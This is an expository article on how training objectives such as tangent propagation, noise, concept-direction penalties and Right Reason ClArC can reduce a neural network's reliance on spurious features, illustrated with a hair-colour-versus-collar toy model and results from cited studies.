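# How training can control which factors a neural network is sensitive to

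## What it means for a network to be sensitive to a factor

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. It also determines, usually without anyone choosing, which properties of the input affect the output. For example, an image classifier may respond strongly to an animal's shape and hardly at all to the lighting, or the reverse. The strength of the response to a factor is the network's sensitivity to it, sometimes called salience. Several lines of research try to set sensitivities deliberately, mostly by adding to the training objective.

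Efforts to control what a network is sensitive to are usually motivated by failures like the following. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that judge from a photograph whether a celebrity has blonde hair. The photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces in which many dark-haired men wear suits, and the networks had learned to treat a shirt collar as evidence against blonde hair. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, scored 96.8% on the clean test set but 58.3% on test images that contain a collar. VGG-16, which has a different design, fell only from 93.7% to 82.8%, so the reliance on collars depends on the architecture as well as on the photographs.

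Backgrounds cause similar problems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave the example of a commercial image tagger that recognised cows in an alpine pasture but missed them on a beach. They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals at camera sites it had seen in training and 41.04% at new sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar at both, so the surroundings are the likelier cause of the difference.

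### Core and spurious features

In the hair example, hair colour is the core feature, meaning one that still predicts the correct answer when circumstances change. The collar is a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably outside it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those whose distribution, among examples with a given label, is the same in training and test data, and spurious features as those whose distribution differs. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use a stricter condition, under which the label depends only on the core feature, so the spurious feature adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. Both definitions depend on something beyond the training examples, either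 the test data or how the labels were produced.

A toy model shows why that matters. Let c be +1 for blonde hair and −1 for dark hair, and let s be +1 for a bare neck and −1 for a collar. Training asks for an output of +4 for blonde and −4 for dark. Suppose that in the training photographs every blonde person has a bare neck and every dark-haired person a collar, so that c and s always agree. Then the model

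f = c + 3s

fits perfectly. So do 4c, 4s, 2c + 2s and every other combination a·c + b·s with a + b = 4. All of them give identical outputs on every training example, and no amount of staring at the training loss will separate them. They part company on a blonde person in a collar, where c = 1 and s = −1. The model 4c gives +4, which is right, and f gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such data underspecified because several hypotheses describe them equally well. Holding back some of the photographs for testing does not help much if they come from the same source. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same correlation as the training set, so a model that exploits it keeps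 its high score until deployment.

### Sensitivity as a derivative

The models f and 4c differ in their slopes. With the other feature held fixed, a small increase in c raises f by the same amount, and a small increase in s raises f by three times as much. The gradient of f with respect to (c, s) is therefore (1, 3), so its sensitivity is 1 to the core feature and 3 to the spurious feature. The gradient of 4c is (4, 0).

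The sensitivity in a general direction v is the directional derivative, which is the change in output per unit of movement when the input moves a very small distance along v. It equals the dot product of the gradient with v. For v = (0, 1), the direction in which only s changes, this gives 3 again. The toy model has the same sensitivity at every input because f is linear. A deep network is nonlinear, so its sensitivity to collars can be large for one photograph and close to zero for another.

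A derivative only describes how the output responds to small changes around a given input. *Best of both worlds* (2021) warns that a large directional derivative does not measure how much a direction contributed to a decision. A small derivative can also be misleading. Suppose the toy model passes its output through the usual S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities. For a blonde person with a bare neck, the score is 4 and the probability of "blonde" is 0.98. This is on the flat part of the curve, so the sensitivity to s is only about 0.05. Yet putting a collar on that person drops the probability to 0.12. Partly for this reason, researchers often take derivatives of the raw score rather than the probability.

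### Concept directions inside a network

A real network receives pixels, and no single pixel stands for a collar, so we look for a usable direction inside the network. A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a given input is that input's activation. If we split the chain after a chosen layer, the front part turns the photograph x into an activation a(x), and the remaining part, the head h, turns that activation into a score for a class such as "zebra".

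Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a simple way to find a direction for a concept, meaning any property of inputs that a person can name. To get one for stripes, an analyst collects some pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at the chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two clouds of points with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. With v scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

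S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

This is the same directional derivative as before, with the activation in place of (c, s). The method doesn't require retraining the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class with the TCAV score, the fraction of its images for which S(x) is positive. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 a neutral one, and near 0 a mostly negative one. Dreyer and colleagues measured a score of 0.21 on the collar images for the ResNet-18 that misjudged collars. The score does not depend on the size of S(x), so c + 3s and c + 0.01s both score 1 for s.

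Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, even when the "concept" is a random handful of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how they also tested the method where the right answer was known, using pictures of objects such as cabs with a caption printed underneath. Some of the networks relied on the object and others on the caption, and fifty people tried to tell which cue each network used. With heat maps of important pixels, 52% succeeded, while with TCAV scores they almost always did. This is decent evidence that TCAV can identify the cue a network uses, at least when the cues are as distinct as a car and a word. Estimated directions are sometimes wrong,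 though, because noise in the data can tilt the classifier's boundary.

### Manifolds and tangent spaces

A CAV is a straight arrow, but the activations it describes need not lie along straight lines. All conceivable activations at a layer can be pictured as points in a room, and the activations that real photographs produce as points on a half-rolled poster hanging in that room. The poster is a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the term also applies in thousands of dimensions.

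The tangent space at a point on the poster is like a stiff card held flat against the poster there. Near that point the card and the poster almost coincide, so an activation can move a little in any direction along the card and still be one that a real photograph might produce. If it moves far along the card, it leaves the poster, and if it moves at right angles to the card, it leaves immediately. At another point on the poster, the card has a different tilt.

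As a head turns from left to right, photographs of it trace a curve through the space of possible pixel values. The straight line between the two profiles passes through a double exposure, which no ordinary photograph of the head would show. A network's sensitivity along a tangent to the curve is therefore its response to changes that real inputs undergo, while sensitivity in other directions may involve inputs that never occur. An estimated concept direction can mix both kinds of direction. Some concepts in language models also appear to follow curves, so the correct direction for a concept changes from one activation to another.

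### Spurious features and noise

Noise is random variation that carries no information about the answer, such as grain in a photograph or an annotator's accidental error. Unlike a spurious feature, it doesn't help prediction even within the training data, except by luck. With a noise term, the toy model becomes f = c + 3s + 0.5n. The 0.5 is due to chance in one finite sample; another sample might give −0.2, and a much larger one would give something near zero. But more photographs of the same sort would not change the coefficient of 3 on s, as long as c and s agree in all of them.

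More data or a general preference for small weights usually reduces sensitivity to noise. But reducing sensitivity to a spurious feature requires information that the data lack, either examples in which c and s disagree or an outside judgement about which of the two is spurious.

A ridge penalty, a common remedy for noise, can even increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli studied linear regression in which the core and spurious features are correlated but not identical, so the data can distinguish them. Without a penalty, the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that comes only from label noise and averages out to zero, so on average the model does not rely on the spurious feature. They then added a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and often improves accuracy on noisy data. This made the model rely on the spurious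 feature, and at the penalty strength that minimises ordinary test error, a stronger penalty would increase that reliance further. The proof covers only linear regression, but their experiments on images of coloured digits follow the same pattern.

Noise also affects which feature a network relies on. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, built artificial data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples and the core feature was much noisier. Large models fitted every training example but failed on around 55% of test cases in the worst-affected group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. They argue that a large model can memorise any awkward example by using its random quirks, and that training favours solutions that memorise less. In their account, a model that relies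 on the spurious feature has to memorise only the few exceptions, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example in which noise makes that feature misleading. When they replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, increasing model size no longer did harm.

### Why networks settle on the easy feature

Networks tend to rely on simple patterns over complex ones, even when both are equally predictive. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had conflated: predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

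The toy model shows one way availability can determine which of several equally good fits training finds. Suppose the model receives the spurious feature amplified, as √3·s, perhaps because it fills more of the picture. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts here from weights of zero and ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That fit puts a weight of 1 on c and √3 on the amplified feature, which gives f = c + 3s. Its squared weights sum to 4, while using c alone would need a weight of 4, for a sum of 16.

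Even a linear model shows this effect when the two features always agree. When they sometimes disagree, linear models are mostly unbiased, and the bias comes from nonlinearity. Hermann and colleagues generated data in which the core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with the shortcut amplified 64-fold. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. In artificial images where the colour of one shape carried the core feature and the colour of another carried the shortcut, enlarging the second shape was enough to make ResNet-18 over-rely on the shortcut.

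Other experiments found preferences in the same direction. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gave networks several equally represented cues and found that the networks' order of preference was much the same across random starts, and that colour was a strong cue. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks preferred the low-level cue and also learned it in fewer passes through the data.

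### Measuring the failure and intervening in training

Average accuracy hides a network's reliance on a spurious feature, because examples that break the feature's correlation with the label are rare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups by label and spurious feature, and reports accuracy on the worst-performing group. In CelebA, with hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training images. A classifier that misclassified all of them and classified every other image correctly would still score above 99% on data with the same proportions.

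| Dataset | Label and spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; land or water background | 97.3% | 60.0% |

These are the study's test results for standard training. Most attempts to do better change the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. A regulariser is a term added to the loss to favour some solutions over others. One example is the ridge penalty, which penalises weights by their size, regardless of what they do. When Sagawa and colleagues made it a thousand times stronger on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. Combined with a loss that concentrates on the worst group, the same penalty gave 86.7%, but that loss requires knowing every training image's group. A regulariser can also target one sensitivity, for instance by penalising the square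 of the toy model's slope in s.

An auxiliary task is a second prediction that the network learns alongside the main one. The two predictions share some layers, so learning the second also shapes the first. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews models that use a similar method. Their loss adds to the main error a weighted error for predicting concepts that people have labelled, such as the signs a doctor looks for in a knee X-ray.

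All of these methods need someone to specify which factors the network should use, and such specifications are imprecise. Hair colour in CelebA correlates with hair length and waviness as well as with gender, as *DDB* (2025) notes, so a network that stops using one of these factors can still use the others. Some correlated features are worth keeping, because, as *Complexity Matters* (2024) observes, they can be benign and informative about the core feature. The labels are also unreliable. *SpurLens* (2025) compared CelebA's hair labels with a recent vision-language model's answers and found that, in many of the cases where they disagreed, people could not determine the colour. The practical problem is to move a model from slopes of (1, 3) towards (4, 0) when nobody observes c or s directly, the labels for both contain mistakes, and c and s agree in nearly every training example.

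## Tangent propagation and added noise

If we know a direction in which the input can move without changing the right answer, we can penalise the slope of the network's output in that direction. Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed this for handwritten digits in *Tangent Prop* (1991). A 3 is still a 3 after a small shift or rotation, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the slope of the classifier's output along such changes towards zero.

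### Penalising the slope along a known transformation

The method needs a direction for each transformation. To get one for rotation, rotate the image x by a tiny angle α, subtract the original pixel by pixel, and divide by α. The result is a tangent vector t, which records how fast each pixel changes as the rotation begins. (Simard and colleagues also blur the image slightly, because rotating a coarse grid of pixels otherwise produces jumps.) The slope of the output along t is G′(x)t, where G is the network and G′(x), its Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. Training then minimises

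E + μ Σₓ Σᵢ ‖Kᵢ(x) − G′(x)tᵢ(x)‖²

Here E is the ordinary error, tᵢ is the tangent vector for the i-th transformation, Kᵢ is the slope we want along it, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Kᵢ is zero for invariance, but a nonzero Kᵢ can be used to train the network to be sensitive to the transformation.

In the toy model of hair colour c and collars s, the collar direction is t = (0, 1). With K = 0, the model c + 3s has a penalty of 9μ, 2c + 2s has a penalty of 4μ, and 4c has none. All three fit the training photographs perfectly, so even a small μ makes 4c the best solution.

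The obvious alternative is to add shifted and rotated copies to the training set. Simard and colleagues argued that this makes learning slow because the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds little information. They compared the two approaches on a tiny network that had to learn a curve with three flat stretches. Training on several points per stretch took 8,000 passes through the data. Training on one point per stretch, with a penalty for any slope there, took 1,300 passes and somewhat less computation per pass, making it about ten times faster overall. They also tried the penalty on 480 real digits, using tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts, and the network generalised better than with ordinary training. These experiments were small, and the digits were easy enough for a linear classifier to separate.

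The computation needed for the penalty grows in proportion to the number of transformations, as *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) points out. The penalty also controls the slope only at the training image itself. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, note that an image sliding sideways follows a sharply curved path through pixel space, so its tangent is accurate only for very small shifts. A network with zero slope at the training image may still change its answer when the digit moves by three pixels. Simard and colleagues relied on the fact that very small transformations add up, so that invariance to horizontal and vertical shifts also covers diagonal ones. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (2026) revisits their tangents for transformations that act together.

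### Learning the directions from data

Rotation has a formula, but most of the ways in which photographs or news stories vary do not. In 2011, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, estimated the directions from the data instead. They started with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an input x into a representation h(x) and whose decoder g reconstructs the input from it. Theirs is contractive, which means that its loss also penalises the Jacobian J of the encoder:

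Σₓ [ reconstruction error of g(h(x)) + λ‖J(x)‖² ]

The two terms conflict. The penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity in every direction, but accurate reconstruction requires it to distinguish each training example from its neighbours. It therefore stays sensitive in only a few directions at each example, and Rifai and colleagues take these to be the tangents of the data manifold. The full procedure has three steps:

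1. Train a stack of contractive autoencoders on all the examples, without labels. (The version in their experiments also penalises rapid changes in J between nearby points.)
2. At each example, compute J and rank the input directions by how strongly the encoder responds to them, using a standard matrix calculation called the singular value decomposition. Keep the top few.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labels, with a penalty on the squared slope of the output along each of the kept directions.

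The last step is tangent propagation with learned tangents and a target slope of zero. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, it reduced errors at every amount of labelled data:

| Labelled training images | Test error without tangent penalty | Test error with tangent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 6.30% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 4.77% | 3.64% |
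| 3,000 | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| Full training set | 1.04% | 0.81% |

Both columns use networks that had the same contractive pre-training, so the difference between the columns comes from the last step. This difference is smaller than the gain from pre-training. With 100 labels, an ordinary neural network had an error rate of 25.81%. In the bottom row, the penalty reduced the number of errors on the 10,000 test images by 23.

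The learned directions also looked sensible. For digits, they were mostly small shifts and rotations, and for news stories, they corresponded to adding or removing related words.

### What random noise does

An older and cheaper trick is to add random noise to each input during training and keep the label the same. This also penalises slopes. To see why, let g be the gradient of a linear model f, and let n be a noise vector whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance q. Then f(x + n) = f(x) + g·n, and the expected squared error for a label y is

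E[(f(x) + g·n − y)²] = (f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)E[g·n] + E[(g·n)²]
= (f(x) − y)² + q‖g‖²

The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, products of different noise components also average to zero, which leaves q times the sum of the squared slopes.

For f = c + 3s and q = 0.1, the added penalty is 0.1 × (1² + 3²) = 1.0, of which 0.9 comes from s and 0.1 from c. The penalty falls mainly on s, as we want, but only because this model has the larger slope there. For f = 3c + s, it would fall mainly on c.

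Training the model a·c + b·s with this noise minimises (a + b − 4)² + 0.1(a² + b²), which is smallest at a = b ≈ 1.9. Reliance on collars has fallen from 3 to 1.9, but a blonde person in a collar gets a score of zero, which favours neither class. More noise shrinks both slopes and leaves them equal.

The problem gets worse if the spurious feature is easier to pick up. Suppose, as before, that the model receives the collar signal amplified, as √3·s, and that the noise has the same variance on both inputs. The best solution is about 0.98c + 2.93s, so the noise barely changes the original model. Noise of a fixed size disturbs a feature less if the feature varies more, so training with noise favours features that vary more, whether or not they are spurious. Ghosh and Thiery point out that in a linear model the penalty added by the noise is the same as the ridge penalty, which Bombari and Mondelli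 found could increase reliance on a spurious feature.

For a nonlinear network, the calculation holds approximately when the noise is small. Earlier analyses had produced a penalty that includes second derivatives. This penalty has no lower bound, so minimising it directly causes trouble. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that training can instead use a penalty on first derivatives only, which is never negative.

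On digits, a penalty in all directions did no worse than one along learned tangents. Zhai and Zhang (2015), in *Manifold Regularized Discriminative Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and penalised the slope of its loss in every direction, using random noise to estimate the slope. Its test error was 0.74%, compared with 0.81% for the Manifold Tangent Classifier, which is a different and larger network. Simply adding the same noise to the inputs gave 1.06%. Accuracy on clean digit images is therefore weak evidence for choosing directions carefully, and better evidence has to come from data in which some small changes alter the right answer.

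### Separate strengths on and off the manifold

In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For most of them, the nearest image of another class was about as close in pixel space as the nearest image of the same class, or closer. A classifier that gave the same answer everywhere within that distance of an image would therefore misclassify some of its neighbours.

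They therefore split the penalty into two parts:

L = L_labels + α₁R_tangent + α₂R_normal

R_tangent covers movement along the manifold, and R_normal covers movement at right angles to it, which is treated as noise. For each part, training searches for the small perturbation of a given length that changes the network's predicted probabilities most, and penalises that change rather than using the slope directly. The tangents come from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Checking every tangent would be too slow, so the search for the normal perturbation favours directions perpendicular to only the tangent perturbation found for R_tangent. Besides α₁ and α₂, the user can choose a different perturbation length for each part.

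Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. The baseline, virtual adversarial training, searches all directions at once for the worst perturbation. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 13.15% | 4.28% |
| Tangent only | 13.87% | 5.62% |
| Normal only | 15.91% | 4.05% |
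| Tangent and normal, set separately | 12.06% | 3.80% |

The combination was best on both datasets, though the part that helped more differed between them. The results also depend on how well one knows the manifold. Yu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the two classes lie on two concentric rings, with only three labelled points on each. Given the true rings, the method classified everything correctly. With rings estimated roughly by an autoencoder, its error rate was 12.45%, about half the baseline's 23.80%.

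### When the answer changes along the manifold

The rings suit the method because each class has its own ring, and moving along a ring never changes the class. Rifai and colleagues assumed that each real class also lies on its own manifold, with few examples in between. After inspecting the directions their method learned, they concluded only that "most tangents do not change the class". Hair colour fits the assumption poorly because it varies continuously from dark to blonde, and there are real people with the shades in between. A classifier whose output does not change along that path cannot distinguish dark hair from blonde.

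Errors in estimating the manifold create a similar problem. Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, took their tangents from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. To find the tangents at a real photograph, they first had to locate it on the generator's manifold. Existing methods often matched the photograph to an image of a different class, in which case the penalty uses directions that belong to another kind of object. Kumar et al. call this mismatch class-switching, and reduced it by changing how they trained the network that locates the photograph.

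A perfect estimate would not remove spurious features either. Photographs of people with and without collars are equally natural, so putting on a collar moves a photograph along the manifold, just as dyeing the person's hair does. A penalty along all tangents reduces sensitivity to both changes.

This can go badly wrong when the training data contain no exceptions, as in the toy model. Hair colour and collars always agree there, so the training points lie on the line c = s, with tangent direction (1, 1)/√2 and normal direction (1, −1)/√2. The squared slope of a·c + b·s is (a + b)²/2 along the tangent and (a − b)²/2 along the normal. Every perfect fit has a + b = 4, so the tangent penalty is 8 for all of them and cannot distinguish between them. The normal penalty is 0 for 2c + 2s, 2 for c + 3s and 8 for 4c, the model we want. No choice of strengths for the two penalties makes 4c the preferred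 solution. A person who knows that collars are irrelevant can supply the direction (0, 1), but it cannot be inferred from the shape of this training set. Estimating tangents from a network's activations instead of its inputs does not by itself remove this ambiguity.

### Networks that are too insensitive

A network can classify images well and still be insensitive to most of what a person would use to identify the object. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. Only ten of these numbers determine the class for digits, and only a thousand for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The researchers combined the numbers that determine the class of one image with the remaining numbers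 from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but their predicted class probabilities were exactly those of the first. The network was no less accurate than a standard one, with 29.5% errors on ImageNet against 30.4% for ResNet-18. An approximate version of the method also worked on ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

Ordinary training produced this insensitivity, without any penalty on slopes. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the usual loss does not push a network to use all the features that indicate the class once a few of them predict the label. To test this, they added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training data but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. When they used background textures instead of the pixel and shuffled them for testing,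 the error rate was 87.8%.

Their remedy targets the numbers in the list that the classifier ignores. A second classifier is trained to predict the class from those numbers, while the network is trained to prevent it from succeeding. This moves information about the class into the numbers that the first classifier uses. For the invertible network, the error without the giveaway pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%, and the error with shuffled textures fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. These are large reductions, but the remaining error is still high for digit classification.

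Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks designed to keep their predictions fixed under any perturbation below a certain size. This is meant to stop attackers from changing a prediction with invisible alterations. The researchers looked for perturbations below that size that change which digit an image shows. Their algorithm finds the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copies some of the differences into the original. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, 50 for each of two ways of measuring perturbation size. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

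When the size of a change was measured by the number of pixels altered, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images. The successful changes altered about 26 pixels on average. On images that people labelled differently after the change, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with their new labels 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels.

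The designers of one network proved that, for 87% of test images, its prediction still matches the original label if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images within this limit, the network kept the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is correct even when the digit has become a different one.

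Tramèr and colleagues give a small mathematical example, similar to the amplified collar, that suggests why such a network did well on the ordinary test set. The core feature takes the values +½ and −½. A spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, and nearly always agrees with the core feature in the collected data. A classifier that relies only on the spurious feature withstands perturbations of up to 0.99, far beyond the point at which the true class changes. Requiring more robustness than the core feature allows therefore rewards reliance on the spurious one. They suggest that MNIST contains such features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but presumably a very weak one among digits in general.

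A smaller limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even networks trained to withstand perturbations of 0.2 were more vulnerable to these class-changing images than undefended networks. Adding small rotations and shifts during training improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

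### From texture towards shape

Recent work has also used similar penalties to change which kind of feature a network relies on. In *Stabilizing Intrinsic Explanations* (CVF's *LENS*, 2026), a paper from a workshop on the geometry of networks' internal representations, Park, Hong and colleagues trained an image classifier that bases its predictions on a set of learned concepts. They added adversarial noise early in training to make its response to small changes smoother, then tested it on images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The standard version relied mostly on texture, while the smoothed version relied clearly more on shape, which people also prefer.

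Their explanation is that a classifier needs a sharply curved boundary to use textures such as fur, because their fine detail changes abruptly across an image, whereas overall shape varies slowly. This is plausible, but the comparison with a standard network cannot separate the effect of smoothness from other effects of the noise. Nobody chose shape as the feature to keep, and the shift towards shape, though useful for recognising animals, would be harmful for telling fabrics apart.

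The smoothed classifier also needed less data. On bird photographs, it reached 65.3% accuracy with a tenth of the training images, compared with 51.0% for the standard version. With all the images, the gap shrank to one percentage point. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of noise. It was highest when Park and colleagues applied noise for the first tenth of training, and it dropped to 72.1% when they continued for the first quarter.

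## Penalties on sensitivity to a named concept

To select a factor deliberately, rather than as a side effect of smoothing, a person has to name it and give the training procedure a way to detect it. In Right for the Right Reasons (RRR; Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), an annotator marks the part of each image that should not matter, such as a shirt collar, and training penalises the squared slope of the network's output with respect to the marked pixels. This resembles Tangent Prop with a target slope of zero, except that a person picks the directions by hand.

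Marking pixels takes a lot of work, and some factors aren't confined to particular pixels. If one hospital's X-rays are slightly brighter than the rest, the mark has to cover the whole image, including the bones that the network needs to use. A concept direction can be estimated from two sets of images, one with the factor and one without, so no one has to mark pixels.

### Shifting the activations

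Anders and colleagues (2022) used concept directions in a framework called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. An artefact here is a spurious feature, like the collar. The framework has two versions, and both shift the activation a(x) along the concept direction v:

a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)v

P-ClArC needs no further training. For each new picture, it sets γ(x) so that the component along v equals the average for pictures without the artefact. A-ClArC sets every picture's component to the average for pictures with the artefact, then fine-tunes the network on the shifted activations. Every activation that reaches the head then has the same component along v, as if everyone were wearing a collar, so the head can't use collars to separate blonde hair from dark.

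All classes share the same activation, so neither version can correct one class without affecting the others. A-ClArC also works indirectly, since its training loss doesn't measure how sensitive the network still is to the concept.

### Right Reason ClArC

Dreyer and colleagues, whose networks had treated collars as evidence against blonde hair, added the sensitivity itself to the loss. Their method, Right Reason ClArC, fine-tunes a trained network on

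L_labels + λS(x)², with S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer and λ sets the strength. It is the Tangent Prop penalty again, applied to activations instead of pixels. In the toy model, with v = (0, 1) for collars, it again favours 4c over c + 3s.

Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune only the head, and freeze the chosen layer and all the layers before it, because otherwise v could stop pointing at the concept. Suppose the layer stores hair colour in its first number and collars in its second, and the penalty makes the output less sensitive to the second. If the earlier layers could change, they might begin to store collars in the first number instead. The penalty would then be zero, but the network would rely on collars as much as before. Freezing prevents this, but it also leaves all the information about collars in the activations, and the head can separate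 hair from collars only as far as the frozen layers already do.

Because the penalty acts on the output, it can target a single class. With several classes, the loss becomes

(Σₖ mₖSₖ(x))²

where Sₖ is the sensitivity of the score for class k and the user chooses the weights mₖ. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, where they had added a camera-style timestamp to half the training pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A timestamp is irrelevant to fish, but a network needs similar features to recognise a digital clock or a scoreboard. Setting m to 1 for tench and 0 for everything else preserved VGG-16's accuracy on the classes that respond most strongly to timestamps, whereas A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced it. Penalising all classes with the new method caused a similar loss.

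To correct every class, Dreyer and colleagues set each class's mₖ to 1 or −1 at random for each picture. On average, the penalty then equals the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the classes. If every mₖ were 1, sensitivities of opposite sign would cancel. For example, if the artefact changes one class's score with a slope of 2 and another's with a slope of −2, the sum is zero and so is the penalty. With random signs, the sum is 0 half the time and 4 or −4 otherwise, so the average penalty is 8, which is 2² + (−2)².

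### What the penalty achieved

Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. In three of them they planted the artefact themselves, in pictures of one class only:

- Bone Age consists of X-rays of children's hands, and the network predicts the child's age group. The researchers brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- ISIC consists of photographs of skin lesions. They hid a text message in the lowest-order bits of between 8% and 12.5% of the melanoma images, where people can hardly see it.
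- ImageNet received the timestamps on tench.
- CelebA already contained the collars.

For the planted artefacts, every picture in the "artefact" test set contains the artefact. For CelebA, the set consists of the test photographs with collars. The VGG-16 results below show accuracy on clean pictures before the slash and on artefact pictures after it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | Right Reason ClArC |
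|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | 78.8 / 49.8% | 78.8 / 49.8% | 78.9 / 77.4% | 77.8 / 69.0% | 78.8 / 77.7% |
| ISIC | 76.2 / 34.9% | 76.7 / 42.8% | 75.1 / 49.0% | 75.2 / 49.5% | 74.3 / 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5% | 68.6 / 49.6% | 68.3 / 62.6% | 67.7 / 60.9% | 68.5 / 62.6% |
| CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8% | 93.7 / 91.2% | 56.6 / 60.8% | 93.0 / 90.4% | 93.6 / 92.6% |

RRR did not help with brightness, because the marked region covered the whole X-ray. It worked well on collars, which appear in a specific part of the image. P-ClArC's results varied widely. It nearly matched the new method on the X-rays but lowered clean accuracy by 37 points on CelebA. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, it lowered clean accuracy on the skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

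Across three network designs and four datasets, Right Reason ClArC had the best or joint-best accuracy on images with the artefact in all twelve cases. Some of the margins are too small to mean much. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, it scored 75.3% and RRR 74.7%, with standard errors of nearly three points. The correction also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images, most of all for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, where it fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. Dreyer and colleagues think such losses occur when the artefact's direction overlaps with directions the network needs, a problem that other methods address directly.

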